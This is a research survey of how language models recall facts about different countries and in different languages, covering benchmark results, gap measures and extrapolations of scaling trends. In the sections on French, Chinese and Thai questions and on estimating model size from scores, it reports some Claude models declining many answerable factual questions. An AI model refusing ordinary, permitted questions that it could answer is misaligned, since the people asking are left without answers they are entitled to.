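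### Which African facts are missing?

To see whether Nigeria was unusual, Afolabi and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 another 6,689 questions in English about all 54 African countries. It scored 96% on culture and 98% on politics, which included questions about capitals, leaders and landmarks, but 26% on official statistics. Overall scores ranged from 29% for Chad to 58% for Morocco.

A strong model is already close to the highest accuracy possible on well-known African facts, which leaves little room for a gap with other continents. The gap remains for facts that few web pages repeat. The team suggests that format matters too, since many of the statistics are in tables in PDF reports, while training text is mostly ordinary prose.

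The Nigerian set shows the same contrast. Across all models and languages, accuracy was 60% on eleven questions about the statistical system, such as what an abbreviation stands for, and 9% on figures from the survey report. A model that answered only those eleven questions correctly would score 11% overall, the same as the weaker 8-billion-parameter model scored in English.

### Questions from native sources

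Translated questions can favour facts that English speakers care about. For *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), native speakers instead wrote 1,064 questions in 11 languages, using local encyclopedias, government sites, dictionaries and folklore collections. The models answered each question in its original language, so language and culture vary together. A low score in Thai could reflect weak Thai, little knowledge of Thailand or harder questions.

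The main score combines the share of all questions answered correctly, $C$, with the share of attempted questions answered correctly, $C_a$:

$$F = \frac{2\,C\,C_a}{C + C_a}.$$

The five models below run from the lowest overall score to the highest.

| Model | English | Korean | Japanese | English minus Korean | English minus Japanese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 32.4 | 12.6 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 22.1 |
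| Qwen3-Next | 39.8 | 14.1 | 10.2 | 25.7 | 29.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.5 | 45.8 | 34.9 | 14.7 | 25.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.8 | 62.4 | 48.0 | −3.6 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.9 | 73.9 | 52.8 | 1.0 | 22.1 |

From the weakest model to the strongest, the gap between English and Korean scores almost disappears, while the gap between English and Japanese stays at 22.1 points. However, the ratio of the English score to the Japanese score falls from 3.1 to 1.4. The Japanese set contains more of the hardest questions, which may be why the gap in points persists.

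These comparisons are between weak and strong models, not between sizes. Among the 21 models, the closest to a size comparison is Seed 2.1 Turbo against Seed 2.1 Pro, both from ByteDance, where some of the team work. Turbo is presumably the smaller model, judging by its name. Pro scored 2 points higher on Chinese questions, 7.5 higher on English ones and almost 20 higher on Thai ones. The gap between Chinese and Thai therefore narrowed from 22 points to 5, but the gap between each model's best and worst languages barely changed, from 30.6 points for Turbo to 30.0 for Pro.

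On the 84 French questions, models with 7 billion parameters or fewer scored between 4% and 23%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion, scored 55.1 on the combined measure, so large models do far better on questions about France than small ones. Small models have no matching results for the other cultures, so the French scores can't show whether the gap between cultures changes with size.

Refusals can also look like a cultural gap. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 68.9 on French questions but 11.3 on Chinese and 16.9 on Thai ones, while the older Opus 4.6 scored 43.9 on Chinese and 51.0 on Thai. Opus 4.7 gave no definite answer to 39% of all questions, compared with 18% for Opus 4.6, so it probably declined many Chinese and Thai questions that it could have answered.

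Web search did little to even out the results. When Chen and colleagues supplied several models with search results, GPT-5.2 and Doubao 2.0 Lite gained 4 to 5 points and DeepSeek V3.2 gained nothing. These gains are surprisingly small, since models score nearly perfectly on *SimpleQA Verified* when they can search. The team blames poorly indexed local websites and models that fail to use what the search returns. Separately, they found direct evidence in English for only 43 of the 913 questions in other languages. The search experiment used a single search system and left out Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a better system might help more.

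### Rising Arabic scores and a warning from Igbo

Larger models do improve on some cultural questions. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge*, Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues (2026) collected 1,623 Arabic prompts that ask for advice or opinions on sensitive subjects such as religion and family. Native speakers from five Arab regions rated six models' replies from 1 (strongly inappropriate) to 5 (fully appropriate). The team trained a scoring model on those ratings and used it to produce these results for models of other sizes.

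| Family | Parameters | Score out of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.8 billion | 1.98 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2 billion | 2.72 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 9 billion | 3.59 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 27 billion | 3.77 |
| Gemma 4 | 5 billion | 3.13 |
| Gemma 4 | 26 billion | 3.81 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 3.86 |

This is good evidence that size helps with Arabic cultural questions. But the test covers no other culture, so the gap with American or French questions could have narrowed or widened.

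The scores also don't measure factual accuracy. Raters marked Gemini 3.1 down mainly for treating settled religious or social matters as open debates, and mentioned factual errors in only 6% of its low ratings. They mentioned factual and scriptural errors in 29% of the low ratings for Fanar 2.0, a model built for Arabic. A one-sentence instruction to follow Arabic cultural norms raised Gemini's score from 3.92 to 4.57, which is more than the difference between the 9-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3.5. Altinisik and colleagues think that size mainly improves factual grounding, but their size comparison has only one overall score per model, so it can't separate factual grounding from the models' attitudes or their ability to follow instructions.

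Multiple-choice scores can also overstate what a model knows. Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, gave eight models the same 59 questions in multiple-choice and open form. One question was how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into five parts. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the right option 97.2% of the time, but only 26.0% of its open answers were fully correct. No other model exceeded 4.5% on the open questions. GPT-4o mini scored 87.0% on multiple choice but only 2.3% on the open questions.

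The open questions ask for two to four sentences of explanation, which is harder than naming a fact. Only one native speaker rated the answers, and the percentages combine prompts in English and Igbo. Even so, the best model's 71-point drop is large enough to matter when interpreting multiple-choice results about other cultures.

Uzor and colleagues also conclude that size doesn't determine cultural knowledge. Among the middling models, GPT-OSS with 120 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion and AfriqueQwen with 14 billion all averaged about 0.1 or less out of 2 for accuracy on the open questions. Llama 3.3 got 99% of the multiple-choice questions right in English. Scores this close to the minimum or maximum leave little room for an effect of size to appear, so questions of intermediate difficulty would be a better test.

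### Does regional training help at equal size?

If models lack facts about a region because those facts were rare in their training data, training on more text from that region should improve accuracy without a larger model. Chen and colleagues compared two 1.7-billion-parameter models on their French questions. CroissantLLM, trained with a focus on French, scored 13.10%, while Qwen3, a general multilingual model, scored 3.57%.

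Those percentages correspond to 11 and 3 correct answers out of 84. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in 20. The other small models show the same pattern. Ministral 3, a European model with 3 billion parameters, scored 19.05%, while Qwen 3.5 with 2 billion scored 5.95%. However, the models differ in much more than their share of French text, and the team presents these results as a trend rather than a controlled experiment.

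The evidence from Nigeria is less clear. N-ATLaS, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 adapted to Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, averaged 9.2% on Nigerian statistics across the four Nigerian languages. Qwen3, with 235 billion parameters, also averaged 9.2%, and Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion, averaged 6.2%. AfroLlama, another 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, averaged 4.5%, but its developers didn't train it on Igbo. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that adapting a model to Nigerian languages doesn't teach it facts about Nigeria. They didn't test the original Llama 3, so their results can't show how much the adaptation added.

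The most controlled comparison is in Arabic. Fanar-1 is the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with further pretraining aimed at Arabic. With each developer's own post-training, Fanar-1 scored 3.35 out of 5 for cultural appropriateness and Gemma 2 scored 2.91. Altinisik and colleagues then gave both base models the same post-training on general conversations translated into Arabic. Nearly all of Fanar's advantage disappeared, with Fanar-1 scoring 2.69 and Gemma 2 scoring 2.63. Some of the team also helped build Fanar, which makes this unfavorable finding about its pretraining more credible.

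Regional pretraining may still help with facts despite this result. Post-training can use fairly few examples to teach a model how to discuss religion or family with an Arabic-speaking audience, but it would need a separate example for almost every obscure date or statistic. A comparable experiment on factual questions would require training two models of the same size on text that differed only in its coverage of one country.

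### Can a widening gap still close?

The gap between two countries can widen as models grow and still close later. The gap between common and rare research topics widens and then narrows, and the gap between countries would do the same if their S-curves had the same ceiling. The gap will remain if one country has a lower ceiling, for example because half of the tested facts about it never appeared in the training text.

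In this invented example, accuracy for the first country follows an S-curve as model size increases. Accuracy for the second country either follows the same curve but needs ten times as many parameters, or levels off at 50%. These two cases can look identical at first.

| Parameters | First country | Second country, same ceiling | Gap | Second country, 50% ceiling | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
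| 1 billion | 18% | 5% | 13 | 5% | 13 |
| 10 billion | 50% | 18% | 32 | 18% | 32 |
| 100 billion | 82% | 50% | 32 | 38% | 44 |
| 1 trillion | 95% | 82% | 13 | 47% | 48 |
| 10 trillion | 99% | 95% | 4 | 49% | 50 |

Testing only the two smallest models would show the gap more than doubling in both cases, with no way to tell which one applied. *CultureForest* has this problem. The largest Qwen 3.5 model of stated size that it tests has 27 billion parameters and averages only 51% at the medium level, so the gap might still be near its widest point. *ADAGE* (2026), a test of culturally grounded reasoning in which language also varies, has the same problem. Gemma 3 rose from chance to 70% in Arabic as it grew from 0.27 billion to 27 billion parameters, while most models stayed near chance in Amharic. These results don't show whether Amharic scores would rise in larger models or stay near chance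 at any size.

Testing larger models from the same family would help distinguish the two cases, provided they were trained on the same text and the test had enough questions. At 100 billion parameters, the gaps in the table differ by 12 points. With 100 questions per country, the standard error of a measured gap is about 7 points, so a 12-point difference between gaps could easily be chance. Three or four hundred questions per country would make it much clearer whether the difference is real.

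A regression can use all the sizes together. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) includes a term for the combined effect of size and language, and the same method would work for countries. Let $p$ be the chance of a correct answer and $N$ the number of parameters, and let $D$ be 1 for questions about the less-documented country and 0 for the other:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log N + \beta_2 D + \beta_3 D \log N.$$

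If $\beta_3$ is zero, the odds ratio between the two countries stays constant as models grow, and the gap in percentage points will widen and then narrow. If it is positive, the second country is catching up faster than that, and if it is negative, the second country is falling behind, as it would if its accuracy had a lower ceiling. Models near the floor need separate treatment, because lucky guesses make the countries look more alike than they are.

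None of this would show why one country lags. To find out, researchers would need to count how often each tested fact appears in the training text, then compare facts from different countries with similar counts. If Nigerian and British facts seen equally often had the same accuracy at every size, the national gap would be another case of the long tail. Afolabi and colleagues propose a more direct test in which statistical tables are added to the training text to see whether accuracy rises. Doing this with models of several sizes would also show whether extra parameters can make up for a missing table and, if so, how many it takes.

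## Does a larger model close the gap between languages?

Larger models answer more questions correctly in nearly every language. It is less clear how far other languages catch up with English, partly because several common measures of the gap also change with a model's overall accuracy. Testers measure the gap by asking the same question in different languages. For example, a model may correctly name Tobias Meister as Brad Pitt's usual German dubbing actor when asked in German but get it wrong when asked in Hindi.

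### Why a model can know a fact in only one language

One reason for the gap is that a model can store the same fact separately in different languages. Training on German text makes the right answer more likely in German, but the model may not use that fact when asked in Hindi. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) tested this in Persian by further training a model on text that never mentioned the tested subjects in Persian, so correct Persian answers had to draw mainly on English text. The model's transfer score was 39.9%, in a test with a floor of 26%, so it could not use most of what it had learned in English when answering in Persian.

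Another reason is spelling. Meister's name looks the same in German and Indonesian, but a Hindi answer needs it in another script. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) used 384 questions from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages, and translated each question into the other 11. Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro could answer in Indonesian every German question it got right, but it could answer in Japanese only 23.5% of the Portuguese questions it got right. These extremes are rough because there were only 16 German and 28 Portuguese questions. But facts generally transferred better between languages with the same script, even unrelated ones such as German and Indonesian.

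The third reason is a weak command of the language itself. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, gave models pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical ending and checked which sentence each model found more probable. Guessing would score 50%. The largest model from each of six families, tested before post-training, scored 97% to 99% in the seven languages with the most web text but only 62% to 69% in the 36 with the least, a group that includes dead languages such as Gothic. Size made little difference in those 36 languages. TinyAya, with 3.35 billion parameters, scored 62%, and Gemma 4, with 31 billion, scored 69%.

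Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasing amounts of help to find out what limits a strong model in better-documented languages. The table shows how often the model answered correctly in both the original language and the translation.

| What the prompt adds | Correct in both |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 34.5% |
| Advice to use knowledge from other languages | 35.3% |
| The name of the original language | 41.4% |
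| The title of the Wikipedia article as well | 47.4% |
| The relevant text from the article | 94.3% |

The last row shows that Gemini can read a text in one language and answer in another, so its main difficulty is recall. Just naming the original language added 7 points, so the model had learned some of the facts it had failed to recall. The article's title is a less reliable hint because it can give away the answer. For example, the German article that answers the Brad Pitt question is called "Tobias Meister".

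### Do larger models carry over more of what they know?

Goldman and colleagues define a model's transfer score as the share of facts it knows in the original language that it also gets right in another. Across seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, this score rose quickly up to 14 billion parameters but gained only about 7 points between 14 billion and 73 billion. The share of questions answered correctly in both languages kept rising. The researchers conclude that the larger models mainly knew more facts in the original language and carried over only a slightly larger share of them.

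A gain of seven points over a fivefold increase in size is still about 10 points per tenfold increase, so transfer was still improving, though more slowly. The transfer score is also hard to compare between models because it can rise with accuracy even when the gap between languages doesn't change. A model that answers each question correctly half the time in every language, at random, has no language gap but a transfer score of only 50%. If its accuracy rises to 90% in every language, its transfer score also rises to 90%.

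Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, tried to remove this effect. They asked each question ten times in each language. If $s$ is the share of correct answers in the original language and $t$ is the average share in the others, they fit the line

$$t = m s$$

across all the questions. A slope $m$ of 1 means that the languages are equal, and a slope of 0.8 means that a question a model always answers correctly in the original language will be right about 80% of the time in the others.

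By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters were equally good at transfer, with slopes of about 0.82 on the *ECLeKTic* questions. The larger model answered more questions correctly in the translated languages (25.4% against 18.0%) and had a higher transfer score (61 against 53.5), but only because it answered more of them correctly in the original languages. In the Gemma 3 family, the slope on the same questions levelled off while accuracy continued to rise.

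The result was different on exam questions. From 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, Gemma 3's slope rose from 0.58 to 0.77, but the raw gap between English and the other languages widened from 2.7 to 6.4 points. Both can increase together. For example, if accuracy rose from 10% to 60% in English and from 6% to 48% in Hindi, the gap would widen from 4 points to 12, but the share of English accuracy carried over to Hindi would rise from 60% to 80%.

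*LiveCLKTBench* (2025) also found that larger models transferred more knowledge between languages in every model family it tested, with smaller gains at larger sizes. The gains were clear for facts about films and sports but not for music, where even the small models did well.

### The three gaps in *The Masked Advantage*

*ECLeKTic* measures whether models can use facts from one language in another. *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models access local knowledge, such as Greek history or Korean law, better in English or in the local language. It covers 79 models and 13 languages besides English, each paired with a place where people speak it. For every language, the models answered 2,058 exam questions that need no local knowledge and between 73 and 1,000 that do, mostly from local exams. They answered both sets in English and in the local language.

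Raw accuracy can't be compared directly between the two sets, since one may simply be harder. The team therefore used an item-response model, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker on one scale. The chance of a correct answer is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}},$$

where $\theta$ is a model's ability with one type of question in one language, and $b$ is the question's difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Translating a question is assumed to leave $b$ unchanged, so the difference between two languages is just the difference between two values of $\theta$.

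The general gap is a model's ability in the local language minus its ability in English, measured on questions that need no local knowledge. The local gap is the same difference measured on questions that do need local knowledge. The adjusted gap is the local gap minus the general gap. It estimates how much the local language helps with local knowledge after accounting for the model's general skill in that language.

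| Languages, from fewest to most resources | General gap | Local gap | Adjusted gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

For Telugu and Nepali, the subtraction is $-0.27 - (-1.22) = 0.95$. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly in English, its chance in the local language would be 23% with the general-question gap of −1.22 and 43% with the local-question gap of −0.27. Switching from English to Telugu or Nepali therefore lowers accuracy much less on local questions than on general ones.

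On general questions, every model in the main comparison did better in English than in any of the 13 local languages. On local questions the results were mixed, and Chinese and French did best against English. The adjusted gap favoured the local language in 98% of model-language combinations. The team concludes that models often have the local knowledge but their weak command of the language masks it.

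### How secure is the local advantage?

The test's design probably exaggerates the adjusted gap. The general questions were first written in English and the local ones in the local language, so each set favours its original language if translation makes questions harder. If translation lowers ability by 0.2, the general gap falls by 0.2 and the local gap rises by 0.2, which adds 0.4 to the adjusted gap. Native speakers checked the English translations of the local questions and the team dropped the poor ones, but even a good translation may give a familiar name an unfamiliar spelling. The original exam questions may also have been in the models' training data.

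Lucky guesses could add to the problem, because they make languages look more alike on hard questions than on easy ones. All the questions are multiple-choice, and the item-response model has no term for guessing. If the local questions are harder, the gap between languages on them will look too small, and that error will appear in the subtraction as an effect of local knowledge.

Translation can't explain why Chinese models had an average adjusted gap of 1.44 on Chinese, compared with 0.74 for the other models, because all of them answered the same translations. The Chinese models may, however, have seen more of the original exam questions. The local advantage is therefore probably real for some models and languages, but its size depends on the test, and its appearance in 98% of cases may too.

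### Why a growing gap can be good news

*The Masked Advantage* also compares model sizes within four families. Its local gap is the local language minus English, so a rise, such as from −0.3 to +0.3, means that the local language is catching up or pulling ahead. The gap rose steeply with size in Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, rose gently in Gemma 3, and stayed roughly flat in Qwen 3.

The adjusted gap also rose, then levelled off or fell in some families. In Qwen 3.5 it peaked near 9 billion parameters. The local gap is the sum of the general gap and the adjusted gap, so if it keeps rising while the adjusted gap stays flat, the general gap must be moving towards zero. So the larger models in these families were mostly getting better at the language, rather than gaining more from being asked about local matters in it.

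Training on a language can have a similar effect without increasing model size. The team tested five models adapted to Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters. All five did better on local questions in that language than in English, while general models did worse in the local language or about equally well in both. The adjusted gap was above average for the Greek and Polish models but slightly below average for the Persian and Arabic ones, so the Persian and Arabic models seem to have improved mainly in their command of the language.

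As with the multiple-choice questions about Igbo culture, these results don't show that a model would write the right answer unaided.

### The English advantage is largest in small models

*Macaron* (Elsetohy, Hadhoud and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions about 20 countries, each asked in English and the local language. Native speakers wrote the questions by filling in templates, such as one about how many of four gifts would suit a friend's wedding. They chose facts that most local people would know, so the results are weak evidence about obscure facts. The table shows multiple-choice accuracy for some of the 21 models tested.

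| Model | English | Local language | English lead, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 47.4% | 36.3% | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 54.2% | 43.4% | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 70.2% | 62.6% | 7.6 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 52.6% | 45.6% | 7.0 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 73.3% | 68.3% | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 74.0% | 68.4% | 5.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, thinking | 76.2% | 75.6% | 0.6 |
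| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.8% | 87.0% | −0.2 |

The improvement with size is larger than it looks in the last column, because guessing alone scores 25%. The smallest Llama model scored 22 points above chance in English but 11 in the local languages, so its margin over guessing fell by half. The 70-billion-parameter model's margin fell by only about a sixth.

On true-or-false versions of the same questions, the English lead in the Llama models grew instead, from 3.3 points at 3 billion parameters to 5.5 at 70 billion. But the smallest model had hardly any room for a gap, because it scored only 55% in English and guessing would score 50%.

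Thinking mode removed almost all of the gap between DeepSeek's English and local-language scores without increasing the model's size, but it didn't help every model. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored equally well in both without thinking. Thinking lowered both scores, and the local-language score fell further, leaving English 4 points ahead.

A comparison of six European languages suggests that model size does less to close the gap. Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, asked 30 open-weight models the same 3,300 quiz questions in each language. The last two columns below give the English score minus the average score in the other five languages, calculated from their figures.

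| Family | Parameters | English lead, smaller model | English lead, larger model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 and 70 billion | 6 points | 3 points |
| Apertus | 8 and 70 billion | 1 point | 1 point |
| Qwen 3.5 | 9 and 27 billion | 3 points | 4 points |
| Granite 4.1 | 8 and 30 billion | 7 points | 8 points |
| OLMo 3 and 3.1 | 7 and 32 billion | 6 points | 9 points |

The published scores are rounded, so one-point changes mean little. The gap differs most clearly between model families. Apertus, a highly multilingual model, had almost no gap at 8 billion parameters, while OLMo, trained mainly on English, had a wider gap at 32 billion than at 7 billion. The 7-billion OLMo model scored only 32% to 34% outside English, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A larger model trained mostly on English may get better at English first.

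### Knowing a country without knowing its language

A model can answer questions about a country accurately but do poorly when questioned in that country's language. *Do You Know About My Nation?* tested 1,760 facts about wars, leaders, monuments and national parks in nine countries, with each question in seven languages. Mixtral correctly located 91% of the national parks in English, but only 25% in Chinese and 20% in Hindi, no better than guessing among the four options. It was not similarly weak on facts about China and India.

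The smaller Llama 2 model did even worse in Hindi, scoring 4% on the monument questions. Guessing among the options should score about 25%, so most of the model's replies must have failed to name a valid option. This suggests that the model's Hindi was weak, rather than that it lacked the facts.

The study also took the facts each model got right in at least one language and measured the share it got right in all seven. For monuments, the share was 63% for GPT-4 and 2% for Mixtral. Mixtral's share was 83% when counting only the languages its developers focused on.

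A country's own language was usually not the best one for questions about that country. This seems to conflict with the local advantage in *The Masked Advantage*, but this study compares raw accuracy, so a large penalty for using Hindi or Chinese could easily outweigh a small local advantage. Its facts also came from English Wikipedia, whereas most of the local questions in *The Masked Advantage* came from local exams. The models are mostly small and old, so their scores are a poor guide to how accurate current models are. However, the country in the question also affects accuracy separately from the language in newer models, including those that answered questions about Britain far better than questions about Nigeria even in Yoruba.

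### More consistent, or just more accurate?

Larger models can give the same answer in two languages more often without linking the languages any more closely, because they are right more often in each. A model that is right on 30% of questions in each language might never give the same answer in both, but one that is right on 90% must do so on at least 80% of questions.

*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) therefore groups pairs of answers by whether both, one or neither is correct, then compares consistency within each group. The last group is the most informative because two wrong answers match only if the model makes the same mistake in both languages, whereas two correct answers nearly always match. The same method would make comparisons between model sizes fairer.

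Training can also change how consistent a model of a fixed size is across languages. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) compared several training methods using 60,000 facts in 12 languages. Ordinary training on correct answers gave the highest accuracy on questions like those in the training set. Another method gave the largest gain in consistency, but that gain disappeared when models wrote their own answers. When the team started from a multilingual model, reinforcement learning with rewards pooled across languages carried over best to written answers and to languages left out of the training.

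### Which languages stay behind in the largest models?

In *Macaron*, the gaps were largest for Amharic, Yoruba, Zulu and the Arabic dialects. These are averages over all 21 models, so they don't show how much of the gap remains in the strongest. In *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical questions, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters was the best open model overall, but it scored 21.7 points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in six languages with more resources.

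The gap is much smaller in the newest closed models, at least on exam questions. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives each Claude model's score in other languages as a percentage of its English score. Anthropic doesn't disclose the models' sizes.

| Model | Spanish | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 96.6% | 94.0% | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 98.5% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
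| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.5% |

Yoruba had the lowest score of the 15 languages in all four models, but its shortfall fell from 13% to 1.5%. The models answered these exam questions in thinking mode at the highest setting, so the scores reflect reasoning as well as recall. On the Nigerian statistics, which test plain recall, models still did much worse in Yoruba than in English on average.

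## How far can these trends be extrapolated?

Researchers have extrapolated these trends to predict how large a model would have to be to recall most rare facts. They have also used them to infer the undisclosed size of a closed model from its score. Both calculations divide a gap in accuracy by the slope of the trend and raise ten to the power of the result, so a small error in the slope causes a large error in the estimated size.

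### A forecast of a quintillion parameters

In an early forecast, Kandpal and colleagues fitted a straight line to the BLOOM models' accuracy on rare Natural Questions and extended it to estimate the size at which a model would match people and a strong trained system. They estimated more than one quintillion ($10^{18}$) parameters. The paper's introduction gives one quadrillion ($10^{15}$), a thousand times fewer. They don't explain the difference, but they note that the required size varies between model families and question sets, so the two figures may come from different fits.

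When accuracy rises slowly with model size, small differences in the estimated slope can easily change the forecast size a thousandfold. Suppose a model scores 20%, the target is 50%, and accuracy rises by 5 points per tenfold increase in size. The model then needs six tenfold increases, or a million times as many parameters. If accuracy rises by 6 points instead, it needs only five, so the required size is ten times smaller. The forecast of a quintillion parameters is also far outside the data. It is nearly seven tenfold increases above the largest BLOOM model, while the BLOOM models span only two and a half.

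The target was also hard to meet because the people had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them and the trained system could look up documents, whereas BLOOM had to answer from memory.

Recall of obscure facts has improved a great deal, even though no model is anywhere near a quintillion parameters. DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 284 billion parameters, is only 1.6 times the size of the largest BLOOM model. It answered 78% of the questions in Li's fifth tier, which includes the founding year of the town of Eliot, Maine. GPT-5.5 answered 67% of the sixth tier, which includes the founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia. BLOOM was tested on different questions, and Li put these in their tiers because one particular strong model could answer them, so the comparison favors newer models. It still suggests that the forecast was much too pessimistic.

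One likely reason is that the forecast describes a bigger BLOOM, trained in the same way on the same text. The largest models in 2022 were trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, while Llama 3 was later trained on 15 trillion. Kandpal and colleagues expected little benefit from extra text, but they were considering roughly fivefold increases. This explanation is compatible with the finding that open-weight models of a given size have barely improved at recalling obscure facts, because that comparison only covers models from September 2023 onwards and a large gain could have come just before.

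The other likely reason is that the forecast used a straight line, which would miss the steep part of an S-curve if the models behind it were near the bottom. For example, the S-curve formula in *Predictable Confabulations* predicts scores of 0.04 at 7 billion parameters and 0.15 at 70 billion for the paper's rarest topic. A straight line through those two points doesn't reach 0.90 until about $6 \times 10^{17}$ parameters, which is close to the old forecast. The S-curve reaches it at 33 trillion, nearly 20,000 times fewer. BLOOM's accuracy might not have followed such a curve, but a good straight-line fit among smaller models can't rule it out.

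### Fifty trillion parameters or 33 trillion?

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored only 0.43 on the rarest topic in *Predictable Confabulations*, school dropout prevention in rural areas. The paper estimates that a score of 0.90 on that topic would take about 50 trillion parameters, roughly 30 times as many as V4 Pro has.

The published coefficients give a lower figure. For the S-curve to return 0.90, the sum inside it must equal $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.197$. The topic has 32 works, and the logarithm of 32 is 1.505, so

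$$1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \times 1.505 - 5.19 = 2.197,$$

$$\log_{10} P = \frac{6.695}{1.48} \approx 4.52.$$

$P$ is in billions, so the answer is about 33,000 billion, or 33 trillion. Rounding doesn't explain the discrepancy, because the answer would rise only to 35 trillion even if all three coefficients had been rounded in the direction that lowers it most. At 50 trillion, the formula predicts a score of 0.92. The paper doesn't show its calculation, so the source of the higher figure is unclear.

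The discrepancy matters less than it seems, because modest changes to the assumptions move the answer further than that.

| Assumption | Parameters needed for 0.90 |
| --- | --- |
| Published coefficients | 33 trillion |
| Slope one standard error steeper (1.57) | 22 trillion |
| Slope one standard error shallower (1.39) | 54 trillion |
| Slope two standard errors steeper (1.66) | 15 trillion |
| Slope two standard errors shallower (1.30) | 93 trillion |
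| Curve shifted to match V4 Pro's actual score | 76 trillion |
| Counting only whether the title is correct | 3.9 trillion |

In the four rows with a different slope, the curve still passes through the same point at 20 billion parameters, the middle of the tested range on a logarithmic axis. The standard error is probably too small because it is calculated as if all 384 pairs of a model and a topic were independent. The team warns that accounting for correlation between results from the same model or topic would widen the uncertainty.

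The row for V4 Pro starts from the model's actual score and uses the formula only to extrapolate from there. The result is higher because V4 Pro scored below the curve, as mixture-of-experts models tended to.

For the last row, the team scored each reference only on whether its title exactly matched a real paper, then refitted the formula and got a steeper slope of 2.08. With the same references from the same models, the estimated requirement falls to 3.9 trillion parameters, about a ninth of the original estimate. The gap doesn't make either forecast wrong, because matching a title is different from producing a fully correct and relevant reference. The model size needed to "know this topic" therefore depends on how success is measured, even within one study.

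Individual models' scores also vary widely around the curve. In the top third of the formula's predictions, the standard deviation of actual scores from predicted ones was about 0.2, so a model of the forecast size could easily score 0.7.

### Where the average line has to bend

The average trend in Li's test can't continue indefinitely either. Setting accuracy to 100% in the fitted line gives

$$\log_{10} N = \frac{1 - 0.242}{0.159} \approx 4.77,$$

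or about 59 trillion parameters. Any larger model would have to score above 100%. At the other end, the line falls below zero for models with fewer than about 30 million parameters.

The overall trend should flatten well before 59 trillion parameters, because models reach the maximum score on the easier tiers first. If a model answers every question in the first five of the seven tiers correctly, its overall score is at least 5/7, or 71%, and all further gains must come from the last two. The steepest slope of any tier is about 30 points per tenfold increase in size. Even if the last two tiers both improved that fast, the overall score would gain only $60/7 \approx 8.6$ points per tenfold increase, a little over half the current rate.

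The trend shows no sign of flattening yet among models of known size. The trend line predicts 75.1% for a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, and V4 Pro scored 77.3% in thinking mode. But V4 Pro is a single model, and it scored far lower without thinking mode.

A bend in the trend would mean that this set of 1,400 questions had few facts left that the models didn't know, not that larger models had stopped learning facts. The best models still miss more than 70% of the most obscure tier, and adding a tier of even rarer facts would give the trend room to continue. For the same reason, 59 trillion parameters is not the size at which a model would know everything.

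### Reading a model's size from its score

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose the sizes of their leading models. Analysts usually estimate them from prices and the speed of replies, which leaves an uncertainty of at least a factor of two. Li proposed using factual accuracy instead, by turning the fitted line around:

$$N = 10^{(A - 0.242)/0.159}.$$

GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which gives an estimate of 10^3.67 billion parameters, or about 4.7 trillion. Each additional point of accuracy raises the estimate by about 16%, so 5 points roughly double it.

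That makes refusals a serious problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. From those scores, the formula estimates 1.1 trillion parameters for the older model and 49 billion for the newer one. A 22-fold cut in size is hard to believe. Refusals are a simpler explanation, since the older model declined 15% of the questions on the fifth tier and the newer one declined 85%.

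### How 9.7 trillion became 1.5 trillion

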